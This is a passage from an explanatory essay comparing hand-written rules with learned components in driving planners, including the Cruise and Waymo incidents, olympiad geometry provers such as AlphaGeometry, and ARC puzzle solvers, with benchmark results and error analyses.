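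A test of LAD's components shows that learned planners can also lack symbols. LAD's starting network received no information about static objects such as cones and barriers. Adding this information to its input raised its score on the hard nuPlan scenes from 59.7 to 68.5. LAD's main novelty, training on questions and answers about driving, added about two more points.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many supposedly hard scenes only require a car to change lanes or find a new route. RAD's results support this. It scored 80.5 on the hard nuPlan scenes, compared with 75.2 for PDM-Closed. The added rules seem to have done little harm on ordinary scenes, where RAD scored 92.31 and PDM-Closed scored 92.12 in one of the paper's tables and 93.20 in another.

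### Known failures and the next surprise

Dauner and colleagues finished PDM-Closed before interPlan existed, so the planner's score of 42 measures how its rules coped with scenes that its programmers had not prepared for. By the time Ghosh and colleagues wrote RAD, Hallgarten and colleagues had published the eight types of scene and explained why PDM-Closed failed on them. RAD's score of 72 measures how well skilled programmers can fix known failures, but it doesn't predict how RAD would handle a ninth type of scene.

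The same consideration affects the comparison with learning, because LAD trained on a million nuPlan recordings and not on interPlan's altered scenes. To judge how each approach handles unforeseen situations, it is fairer to compare LAD's score of 40 with PDM-Closed's 42, which is practically a tie. RAD's lead over LAD shows how quickly people can extend hand-written rules once they know what is missing.

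Ghosh and colleagues respond to the charge of overfitting by arguing that lane changes and replanning are general driving skills. This is a good argument for those two additions, since a car needs them in many situations that no benchmark includes. The hard nuPlan scenes are weaker support, because researchers had selected them because PDM-Closed failed on them. For the same reason, PDM-Closed's rank on the hard scenes of nuPlan-R is a somewhat unfair measure of the planner.

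In a less encouraging result, the complete RAD planner scored 72 on the 80 benchmark scenes but 93.0 on a separate set of interPlan scenes that Ghosh and colleagues used to test its components. The separate scenes may just have been easier, but the rules may also have fitted them particularly well.

The rule for blocked roads shows how a repair can go wrong, because it assumes that a blockage is something to get around. When police cars block the road to hold back traffic, the right response is to wait. None of interPlan's eight types includes such a scene, so a high score does not show how RAD would respond to one.

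In a better test, people who had not worked on the planner would invent new scenes after it was finalised. Even those scenes would cover only situations that the testers could imagine.

### The Cruise accident

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of them and a human-driven Nissan pulled away from a traffic light side by side. Ahead of them, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. The Nissan hit her and knocked her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

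Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's findings with those of a law firm into a timeline. The table below condenses that timeline, with times in seconds from when the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the Cruise car's lane while the car speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
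| −4.8 | The car's forecasts for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, then identifies her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane; braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 | The car sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
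| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | A slipping wheel triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Cruise's software had a procedure for what to do after a collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would often pull over out of traffic and otherwise stay where it was, depending on factors such as who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise has not published the code, so outsiders can't confirm that people wrote all of it by hand, but the company describes the procedure as a designed response with definite inputs.

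Two of the symbols were wrongly grounded. The car had hit the woman with its front, but the software recorded a side impact. Cruise reports Exponent's finding that this misclassification led the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move across. According to Koopman, one source of the first error was that the car's own body largely hid the woman from its laser sensors at the moment of impact, and the software depended on recent tracking to work out where the impact had occurred.

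The procedure also seems to have had an unstated condition that nobody is under the car. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions but disastrous if someone is trapped, and Cruise mentions no check for this in its description of the inputs. Suppose a cyclist rides into the side of the car and falls under it. The software could correctly record a side impact and locate the car on the map, and still drag the cyclist. A better impact detector would not prevent this, although it would have prevented what happened on 2 October.

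A programmer could add the symbolic test "nobody is under the car", but the software would have to determine reliably whether it was true. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them after the collision but did not identify or track them, so a test that relied on its output might still have failed.

Koopman proposes a fix that depends less on the car's perception. After hitting something that might be a person, the car should wait briefly for remote staff. In the Cruise accident, remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Koopman adds that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be underneath it.

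The accident also involved a coverage gap. The software had forecasts for both the Nissan and the woman before the Nissan hit her, but it did not consider that two road users other than the car itself might collide. It therefore did not treat the situation as dangerous, and the car kept speeding up, reaching 17.6 mph by the time the Nissan hit her.

A learned model was also part of the problem. It predicted that the woman would be out of the car's lane by the time the car arrived, so the car accelerated towards her while she was still in the lane. The model was right that she would leave the lane, but California's traffic law requires drivers to take care near a pedestrian in a crosswalk, by slowing down or by other means, and Koopman thinks the car may have broken that law. A strict rule to slow down for anyone in a crosswalk would probably have given the car more time to react.

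### How rare the failure was

Some Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision, and their discussions included the phrase "insane hypothetical". Before the accident, the scenario would have sounded like one of the objections McCarthy's stubborn listener makes to the river puzzle. Koopman responds that developers' feelings about what is reasonable should not replace systematic safety engineering.

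After about three weeks of searching its driving records and running simulations, Cruise estimated that its collision software could cause another accident with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 vehicles in the recall drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would have one such accident about every three and a half months to three years. A million-mile test programme would most likely not produce one, but a company running a large fleet should expect it.

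Cruise paused its driverless operations and wrote a software update that it said would have kept the car still on 2 October. The recall report describes the remedy only as a change to the collision detection software, so an outsider can't tell whether Cruise corrected how the software classifies impacts, added a check for someone under the car, or did both. Either change could pass a simulation of the original accident, but only the check would protect the cyclist.

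### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Waiting for a human also depends on an unstated condition, which became apparent at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

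Sometimes, however, a car asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut produced a surge of these requests, and Waymo acknowledges that the backlog delayed some cars and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that self-driving cars generally stop when they are unsure. When many cars do this at once, even for a minute, they can block a city's main roads.

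The rule for dark signals was sound and usually worked. But in doubtful cases the cars asked a team for help, and the team could keep up only if few cars asked at the same time. When requests arrive faster than the team can answer them, the backlog keeps growing. Requests are normally spread over the day because the cars' problems are unrelated, but a power cut gives all the cars the same problem at once. Waymo said the outage had exposed limits in processes it designed during its early deployment, according to IoT Insider. The company responded with an update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reported.

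Waymo's experience shows that the number of requests matters as well as the quality of the answers. It doesn't refute Koopman's proposal, because cars that have just hit someone should be far rarer than cars at dark signals. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic could also have encouraged Cruise's engineers to make cars clear the road quickly.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

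On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the DMV acted because three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 and another incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that in the Highway 280 incident, a Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, but continued its service on ordinary streets.

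Neither the DMV nor Waymo seems to have given a technical cause when the order became public. A network might have missed the cones, the planner might have had no suitable way to handle the closure, or a learned planner might have produced a bad plan with no hand-written rule involved. All of these would look the same from outside the car. Exponent could separate the causes of the Cruise accident because it had the car's internal records, including what the software had recorded as the point of impact.

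The DMV did make one finding relevant to repairs in general. Waymo's cars had already entered construction zones on 18 May 2026, and the incidents continued even after the company took corrective steps under an earlier restriction. Waymo already knew about this kind of failure, unlike RAD's hypothetical ninth type of scene.

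## Olympiad geometry: rules that are theorems

A theorem of Euclidean geometry holds for every figure that meets its conditions, whereas a rule for getting around roadworks may fail at the next closure. The rules of addition are general in the same way as the theorem, since they hold for numbers of any length. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a neuro-symbolic system from Google DeepMind whose hand-written rules are theorems of Euclidean geometry. The researchers tested it on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each.

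In the terms of the warehouse example, $u$ is 1 for such rules, because a theorem has no exceptions. But $c$, the share of cases covered, can be low. For example, AlphaGeometry's input language could not express about a third of the olympiad's geometry problems.

### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

A person first translates the problem into a DSL with nine predicates, which are basic statements such as "AB and CD have the same length" or "A, B and C lie on one line". A deduction engine then applies if-then rules to these statements, building on 75 rules that Shang-Ching Chou and colleagues wrote for an earlier prover. The engine tries the rules on every combination of points, adds the conclusions to its known facts, and repeats until nothing new follows.

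If-then rules are clumsy for long chains of angles and ratios, so Trinh and colleagues added an algebraic step. It gives each line a variable for its direction, which makes an angle the difference between two variables and an equality of angles a linear equation. Logarithms turn equal ratios of lengths into equations of the same form. The engine then solves all the equations together by Gaussian elimination. For example, if $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the logarithms of four lengths, it might have

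$$a - b = b - c \quad \text{and} \quad d - c = a - d$$

The first equation gives $a + c = 2b$ and the second gives $a + c = 2d$. So $b = d$, and two of the segments have the same length.

Many olympiad proofs also need a point that the problem doesn't mention. There are infinitely many points one could add, and the rules don't say which will help. AlphaGeometry uses a small language model, with 151 million parameters, to suggest one. Trinh and colleagues illustrate the process with a triangle ABC in which AB = AC, where the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal:

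1. The engine starts from AB = AC and runs out of new facts without reaching the goal.
2. The language model suggests a point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now has two more facts: BD = DC, and B, D and C lie on one line.
4. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, since they share AD. A rule says that such triangles have equal angles, so the angle at B in one equals the angle at C in the other.
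5. Since D lies on BC, these are also the base angles of the original triangle.

If the engine still has no proof, AlphaGeometry's network suggests another point and the engine runs again. A badly chosen point wastes time, but it can't make a false statement provable, because adding a point doesn't change the rest of the figure. This differs from systems where the network reads digits or detects pedestrians, since a misreading there can corrupt the answer.

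Reliable rules also supplied the training data. Trinh and colleagues ran the engine on nearly a billion random sets of premises and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. Whenever a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the theorem, they had an example of a helpful extra point. Without using any human-written proofs, they produced 100 million theorems with proofs, nine million of which contained such points.

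### A wrong step in a published proof

Theorems have conditions too. Two triangles that agree in two sides and an angle not between them may not be congruent, unless the side opposite that angle is the longer of the two. The engine measures a numerical drawing of the figure to check such conditions, for instance that two points are distinct or that three points don't lie on one line.

AlphaGeometry is best known for solving 25 of 30 olympiad problems. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found that one of the 25 published proofs was wrong. In the proof for the first problem of 2020, step 9 compares an angle between the lines NO and NM with an angle between NO and NE. The step is valid if M, N and E lie on one line, but nothing earlier in the proof establishes this.

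The step therefore has an unstated condition, even in a system built from theorems. Duan and colleagues suspect a mistake in the implementation, since the code that applies the theorems can be wrong even though the theorems are certain. *Euclean* (2026), a paper on expressing geometry problems in a general proof language, also mentions documented soundness problems in AlphaGeometry's DSL. One bad proof in 25 is still a far better record than any set of driving rules has achieved on unfamiliar scenes.

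### Problems the language could not state

The 30 test problems included only those that AlphaGeometry's language could express. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. They took all 45 geometry problems from the 2000 to 2024 olympiads and split some in two, making a set of 50.

| | AlphaGeometry | AlphaGeometry2 |
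|---|---|---|
| Problems the language can state | 33 (66%) | 44 (88%) |
| Problems solved | 27 (54%) | 42 (84%) |
| Solved by the engine alone | 14 | 16 |
| Stated but not solved | 6 | 2 |

The first system's success rate falls from 83% to 54% when the test includes problems that cannot be expressed in its formal language. Trinh and colleagues reported that this language covered 75% of problems, but they excluded combinatorial geometry.

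AlphaGeometry2 solved 15 more problems than its predecessor. At least nine of the 42 it solved were problems that the old language could not state, since that language covered only 33. Much of the gain thus depended on people extending the language by hand. They added:

- questions that ask for the size of an angle or a ratio;
- linear equations between several angles or lengths;
- eleven types of statement about moving points, such as "when X moves along this line, Y stays on a fixed circle";
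- figures that one can't draw step by step, such as a triangle whose incentre I satisfies IA = 2·IB.

They also let two names refer to the same point, which the old engine could not handle. Suppose the task is to prove that lines $a$ and $b$ cross at a point X on a certain circle. It may be easier to take the point X′ where $a$ meets the circle and prove that X′ lies on $b$. Then X and X′ must be the same point.

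The new engine was also over 300 times faster, and larger language models suggested the points. Six problems still could not be expressed in the language, which has no way to state inequalities or refer to an arbitrary number of points. For example, the engine has no rule that the longer side of a triangle lies opposite the larger angle. Chervonyi and colleagues listed several pages of inequality rules that it would need and left them for later work. The engine also lacks rules for advanced techniques such as inversion, which two unsolved problems seem to require.

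A gap in the language can be harder to notice when a problem almost fits it. The first problem of 2004 asks for a proof that a certain point P lies on side BC of a triangle. The old language had no predicate for "between", so the translation asked only for a proof that P, B and C lie on one line. AlphaGeometry proved this with sound rules, and found that one of the premises was unnecessary. But this is a weaker theorem than the one the olympiad set because, as Trinh and colleagues point out, the proof doesn't guarantee that P lies between B and C.

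### How much the rules achieve without learning

AlphaGeometry's language model raised the score from 14 to 25, which looked like strong evidence for learning, but later work complicates this interpretation. The table gives results on the 30 problems that AlphaGeometry's original formal language could express. Trinh and colleagues estimate that an average gold medallist would solve 25.9 of them.

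| System | Uses a neural network | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rules | No | 7 |
| Rules and algebra | No | 14 |
| Rules, algebra and older hand-written hints for extra points | No | 18 |
| Wu's method | No | 15 |
| Wu's method with rules and algebra | No | 21 |
| Faster engine with random extra points | No | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 (24 without the wrong proof) |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | Yes | 27 |
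| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 30 |

Duan and colleagues got 25 by adding points at random. Their own system, HAGeo, uses hand-written hints instead of a language model. It calculates coordinates for the figure and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that falls on a circle. A theorem often explains such a coincidence, so HAGeo adds the point and runs the engine again.

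Duan and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 attempts per problem, fewer than AlphaGeometry had used. But they had also changed some of the engine's rules and made it about 20 times faster, and they did not try AlphaGeometry's language model with the new engine. The scores therefore can't show that random points are as good as learned ones. Their larger set of 409 problems allows a better comparison, because both of their own methods used the same engine and 2,048 attempts per problem. They solved 50% with random points and 64% with HAGeo's hints, so the choice of points matters. AlphaGeometry solved 43%, but with a much narrower search than in its original tests.

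With its hints and 8,192 attempts, HAGeo solved only 9 of the 65 hardest problems. Learning also made a larger difference in AlphaGeometry2, whose engine solves 16 of the 50 problems alone and 38 with a language model and a single search. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) describes TongGeometry, another system with a learned guide, which solved all 30 problems in the smaller set.

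### Wu's method

The Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published a different approach in 1978. His method describes the figure with coordinates, turns the problem into polynomial equations, and checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. It has no list of geometric rules and usually doesn't need extra points added to the figure.

The isosceles triangle gives a small example. Put B at (0, 0), C at (2, 0) and A at $(x, y)$. The premise AB = AC becomes $x^2 + y^2 = (x-2)^2 + y^2$, or $4x - 4 = 0$. The base angles have tangents $y/x$ and $y/(2-x)$, and these are equal if $2y - 2xy = 0$. But

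$$2y - 2xy = -\tfrac{y}{2}\,(4x - 4)$$

The conclusion is a multiple of the premise, so it is zero whenever the premise is. A harder problem has many equations, and Wu's method divides the conclusion by them in turn and checks whether the remainder is zero.

In theory, Wu's method can decide any geometric statement made of equations, and it automatically finds which degenerate cases to exclude. Trinh and colleagues reported that it solved only ten of the 30 problems. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a retest on a laptop in which it solved 15, all but one within five seconds. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of those 15.

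Its failures also had little to do with the mathematics. Four problems could not be expressed in the software's input language, and on others the laptop ran out of memory. The main drawback is poor readability, since a page of polynomial division proves a theorem without giving a student any idea why it is true.

### From geometry engines to general provers

At the 2024 olympiad, Google DeepMind still divided the work between two systems. AlphaGeometry2 found its proof of the geometry problem within 30 seconds, and AlphaProof worked in Lean, a general language for mathematical proofs. Their combined result, which Google DeepMind announced in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), was one point short of gold, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026).

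In Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code. A small program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from definitions and earlier results. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, covers many branches of mathematics, but Trinh and colleagues had avoided Lean because stating most olympiad geometry problems in it required a lot of groundwork.

A year later, Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, reaching gold level. Both wrote ordinary mathematical prose, without a geometry engine or Lean. AlphaGeometry2, now connected to a Gemini model that translated the question, solved that year's geometry problem in 20 seconds.

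Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a language model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to score a perfect 42 at the olympiad, in July 2026. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had scored 35 the year before. *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that Huawei's system also got full marks, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42.

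Lean provers have also advanced. *MechGeo* (2026), which describes a Lean system for olympiad geometry, lists three other systems that each produced verified solutions to all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, a contest for university students in North America.

Chervonyi and colleagues translated all of AlphaGeometry2's training data from its domain-specific language into English and trained a model of the same size on it. When paired with the engine, this model solved just as many olympiad problems. The result helps explain why models could do without the domain-specific language, which had been necessary only for the engine.

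### What geometry gained and lost

A general language such as Lean removes most of the coverage gap, because it can express inequalities, solid geometry and proofs that use complex numbers without a new predicate for each. It also reduces the amount of code that people must trust, since one widely used kernel checks proofs from every field.

Lean also exposes hidden conditions. The first proposition in Euclid's *Elements* constructs an equilateral triangle by drawing two circles and taking a point where they cross. Euclid never proves that they cross, although any drawing makes it obvious. *Euclean* contrasts two ways of handling this. An older geometry system built on Lean leaves the check to an outside solver. With Mathlib's standard definitions, the theorem must state that the distance between the centres is less than the sum of the radii and more than their difference. The condition holds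 in Euclid's figure because both circles have a radius equal to that distance, but the proof must include this step.

Proving geometry problems in Lean is slower than working through a short list of rules, because a Lean prover has a vast library to choose from. HAGeo, which uses such a list, solved the geometry problems of 2024 and 2025 in under 20 seconds each on ordinary processors. In *Euclean*, an open model called Goedel v2 proved 13.6% of a large collection of geometry problems in Lean, and 15.1% after further training. These figures are weak evidence about the best provers, and some of the statements were probably impossible to prove because software had translated them wrongly.

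*MechGeo* recovers some of the old efficiency by having an outside algebra program search for a certificate, which Lean then checks. For the isosceles triangle, the certificate could be the factor $-y/2$. Finding such a factor may take a long search, but Lean only has to multiply it out. If the algebra program makes a mistake, Lean rejects the certificate, whereas the faulty step in AlphaGeometry's 2020 proof went unnoticed until people read it. The prose proofs that earned gold in 2025 also depend on a careful reader to catch errors.

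Both kinds of system need problems to be translated correctly into a formal language. "P is on BC" can mean that P is on the line BC or on the segment between B and C, and a reader usually checks the diagram to see which. Gemini translated 33 of the 44 problems that AlphaGeometry2's language can express. When experts checked *Euclean*'s translations of 180 competition problems into Lean, the first choice was right for 49%, and at least one of the first five was right for 73%. Lean's kernel can't detect a mistranslation, because the mistranslated problem may still be a valid theorem. Marra and colleagues point out that a formal guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the specification captures it, and capturing it is harder still for systems that act in the physical world.

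## ARC puzzles: choosing among rules that fit the examples

A formal geometry problem specifies exactly what to prove, even if its translator meant a different problem. A few examples of what a computer should do specify much less, because many different rules can reproduce them. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, tests whether a solver can find the intended rule from such examples.

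Each puzzle, or task, typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then receives a new input and has two attempts to produce the entire output grid. Case and Danger (2026) explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that no two tasks share a rule, so nobody can program all the rules in advance. But the rules use only ideas that nearly everyone understands, such as movement, counting and whether two things are the same.

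The solver receives each grid as a table of numbers, where each number stands for a colour, so a system can't fail because a neural network misread a photograph. In most ARC systems that use programs, the network instead writes the program $f$ or helps to find it.

### A language of 160 functions

Michael Hodel wrote a DSL for these puzzles, which LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, later used to study people's mistakes. It has 160 primitives, which find objects, rotate or recolour them, compare their positions, and combine other functions. Hodel also wrote 400 programs by hand, one for each training task in the original set, ARC-AGI-1. A short program in the language looks like this:

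```
x1 = objects(I, T, F, T)
x2 = argmax(x1, size)
O  = subgrid(x2, I)
```

`I` is the input grid and `O` is the output. The program divides the grid into objects, picks the largest and cuts it out. The letters T and F (true and false) in the top line define what counts as an object. All its cells must have the same colour, cells that touch only at a corner aren't connected, and the background isn't an object. Someone had to choose these definitions, just as CLEVR's developers had to choose a meaning for "left".

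The language can express far more than Hodel's own 400 programs. Hodel had written none for ARC-AGI-1's evaluation set, so LeGris and colleagues used a language model to write programs in Hodel's language for 392 of its tasks. The model wrote correct ones for 361, or 92%. The team kept only programs that gave the right answer, so the figure measures what the language can express. A solver that doesn't know the answer could find far fewer.

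The difficulty is that a wrong program can also reproduce the examples. In this invented puzzle, each input contains two shapes and the output is one of them:

| | Left shape | Right shape | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 7 red cells | 4 blue cells | Red shape |
| Example 2 | 9 green cells | 6 yellow cells | Green shape |
| Test | 3 red cells | 8 blue cells | ? |

The program above reproduces both examples and returns the blue shape for the test. Changing its middle line to `argmin(x1, leftmost)` makes it pick the leftmost shape. This version also reproduces both examples, but it returns the red shape for the test. A program that keeps whichever shape has an odd number of cells does the same. All three are fitting programs, meaning that they reproduce every example. The "leftmost" program depends on the unstated condition that the largest shape is on the left, which is true in both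 examples but false in the test.

### From brute-force search to 91%

The system that won the first ARC contest, in 2020, used no neural network. It tried combinations of hand-written functions by brute force, kept those that reproduced the examples, and solved about 20% of the hidden tasks. This method works only for short programs, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with program length. With 160 functions, there are about 4 million sequences of three and about $10^{22}$ sequences of ten.

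A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. According to Case and Danger, its designers removed every puzzle that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in one task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the official report on that year's contest, states that at least two members of the public solved each task without training. The best contest entry scored 24% on the private tasks.

A year later, the set was nearly solved. In the results of 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private tasks and four teams passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Chen also won the contest's Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

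These scores don't mean that hand-written functions have caught up. The best systems of 2025 used DSLs mainly to generate large numbers of practice puzzles for language models. However, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a strong 2026 entry, scoring 87.22 on the contest's public leaderboard, in which several agents separately write and test programs. A further step then inspects their solutions and revises the output grids, so the submitted answer may not be one that any program produced.

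### Building a language from the training puzzles

*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a system loses when it has to submit a program instead of a bare answer. This required a domain-specific language (DSL), but the first two, both designed by people, could not express enough of the 1,000 ARC-AGI-2 training tasks. One worked on whole grids and single cells, and the other treated a grid as a tree of objects and their relations.

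They then used language models to extend the designs. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed one to three main ideas for each training task. In six stages, with help from the coding agent Claude Code, they took the most common ideas the language still lacked, wrote functions for them, and checked the functions on the relevant tasks. They did not look at the 120 evaluation tasks. The resulting language has 91 functions, about half of which deal with objects and relations. It is only partly hand-written, because people and models produced it together.

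The procedure added dedicated functions only for ideas that occurred in at least three training tasks. Each function also gives a word one fixed meaning. For example, `holes` returns regions of background that don't reach the edge of the grid, and its code treats cells as connected only if they share a side. An empty cell with coloured cells above, below, left and right of it therefore counts as a hole even if the four diagonal cells are empty, though a puzzle's author may not see it as one.

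### Programs compared with direct answers

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues tested three ways of solving the 120 evaluation tasks with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the first, the model predicted each output grid directly 12 times, and a majority vote determined the two attempts. In the second, it wrote up to 16 programs per task, which the researchers ran on the examples. The third was an evolutionary method that started with one or two of the model's programs and modified them automatically. They counted a task as solved if a method got every test grid right in at least two of three runs.

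| | Tasks solved, of 120 |
|---|---|
| Direct answers | 93 |
| Best method that used DSL programs | 68 |
| At least one method that used DSL programs | 72 |
| Direct answers only | 28 |
| DSL programs only | 7 |

Requiring a program therefore lost 25 tasks. More freedom in how to write the programs helped only partly. With programs in ordinary Python also counted, 81 tasks were solved by at least one program method, but another 21 were still solved only by direct answers.

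The direct method's slightly larger budget of 16.7 model calls per task doesn't explain its lead. With 1.4 calls per task, it scored 63.8 under the leaderboard's rules, which give partial credit when a task has several test grids. The evolutionary method needed 5.2 calls to match that score, and plain program sampling needed 9.9.

The gap was larger with a stronger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Eight direct predictions per test grid scored 110.2, while eight programs per task scored 73.0 in Python and 67.0 in the DSL. Memorisation may explain some of the gap, because the evaluation tasks are public and could have been in the models' training data. Having memorised a grid helps a model more when it predicts the grid directly than when it has to write a program.

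VADAR, the program-writing system for photographs, also scored below a model that answered directly. Poor vision caused many of VADAR's errors, but ARC has no photographs to misread. Programs may have scored lower on ARC because a direct answer has to be right for only one grid, whereas a program needs an exact definition of every idea it uses. A model may recognise the intended shape in the test grid without being able to write a definition that picks out the right shape in every grid. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

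One practical advantage of programs over direct answers is that a computer can check them against the examples. A solver can stop early once it has two programs that fit the examples but predict different outputs. Stopping early saved 38% of the permitted model calls in plain sampling and 49% in the evolutionary method, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Genetic search from a model's first drafts

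The evolutionary method is a genetic search. It scores each program by how many examples it reproduces, makes random changes to the better ones, swaps parts between them, and repeats. None of this needs the language model, and the search took a median of seven seconds per task when it started from two programs.

The table shows the scores for programs in the DSL and in ordinary Python, under the leaderboard's rules:

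| | DSL | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Two programs from the model | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| The same two, after genetic search | 58.4 | 60.3 |
| Up to 16 model calls, with genetic search | 66.9 | 68.4 |

In plain sampling, Python outperformed the domain-specific language (DSL) in all 15 comparisons, by 1.7 to 12.2 tasks. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues attribute this to the models' long training on Python. Genetic search narrowed the gap because the DSL's small functions are easier to exchange than pieces of free code, which crashed the underlying libraries 4.4 times as often. A DSL's limited vocabulary also makes it easier for a person to read, but a computer can check a Python program against the examples just as well.

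A model may not need people to give it a language for writing rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of tests made up of small games with unstated rules. The model developed its own shorthand language and used it to write down the rules it discovered.

Genetic search depends heavily on where it starts. When it began without programs from the language model, it found no fitting program for any of the 120 tasks in three runs. Random programs are so far from the target that small improvements rarely lead to it.

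Dyachenko (2026), in *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2*, tried the combination with a much smaller model and a more restrictive language. The language has 41 operations, and every program consists of 20 instructions whose values stay within fixed ranges, so a program still runs after a random change, though it may be wrong. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, writes only the starting programs. The search tests 8,000 programs at a time for up to 200 rounds, or up to 1.6 million programs per task.

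The model's own programs solved 2 of 60 tasks, and genetic search raised this to 6. Searches that started from random programs solved none, but Dyachenko notes that their settings changed during development, so they were not a proper control. The paper describes the 60 tasks as evaluation tasks, but several of the task codes in its results appear to belong to older, easier training puzzles. The score therefore can't be compared with other ARC-AGI-2 scores, though the rise from 2 to 6 still shows how much the search added to the model's own programs.

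Dyachenko also suggests how to interpret a failed search. If the best score stays low, the language probably can't express the rule, which is a coverage gap. If the score is high but stops rising, the search is probably stuck among programs that are nearly right. If the score is still rising when the search ends, more time might help.

### Fitting programs that failed the test

Dyachenko's search found a program that fit the examples for nine tasks, but the program gave the wrong test output on three of them. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. Their system had fitting programs for 106 of the 120 tasks but solved at most 68, so on at least 38 tasks a program reproduced every example and still failed the test. Of the 28 tasks that only direct answers solved, 27 had a fitting program.

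A system can fail in this way because it picked the wrong program or because it had no right one to pick. In plain sampling with 16 programs per task, the numbers were as follows:

| | Tasks, of 120 |
|---|---|
| At least one program fits the examples | 102–106 |
| At least one fitting program also gives the right test output | 71–72 |
| The system submits a right output | 61–64 |

On about 30 tasks, every program that fit the examples was wrong. Choosing perfectly among the fitting programs would have solved only 8 to 11 more tasks. Most failures arose earlier, when the model wrote programs that captured something true of the examples but not the intended rule. In the 188 cases where the search reached its limits, quadrupling them never changed the result.

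The choice among fitting programs was close to arbitrary. The system ranked programs by how many examples they reproduced, which doesn't distinguish between programs that reproduce all of them, and it broke ties in favour of the program written later. For its second attempt, it used the highest-ranked program that gave a different test output. Stopping at the first fitting program, and so losing the second attempt, reduced the score from 66.3 to 56.0.

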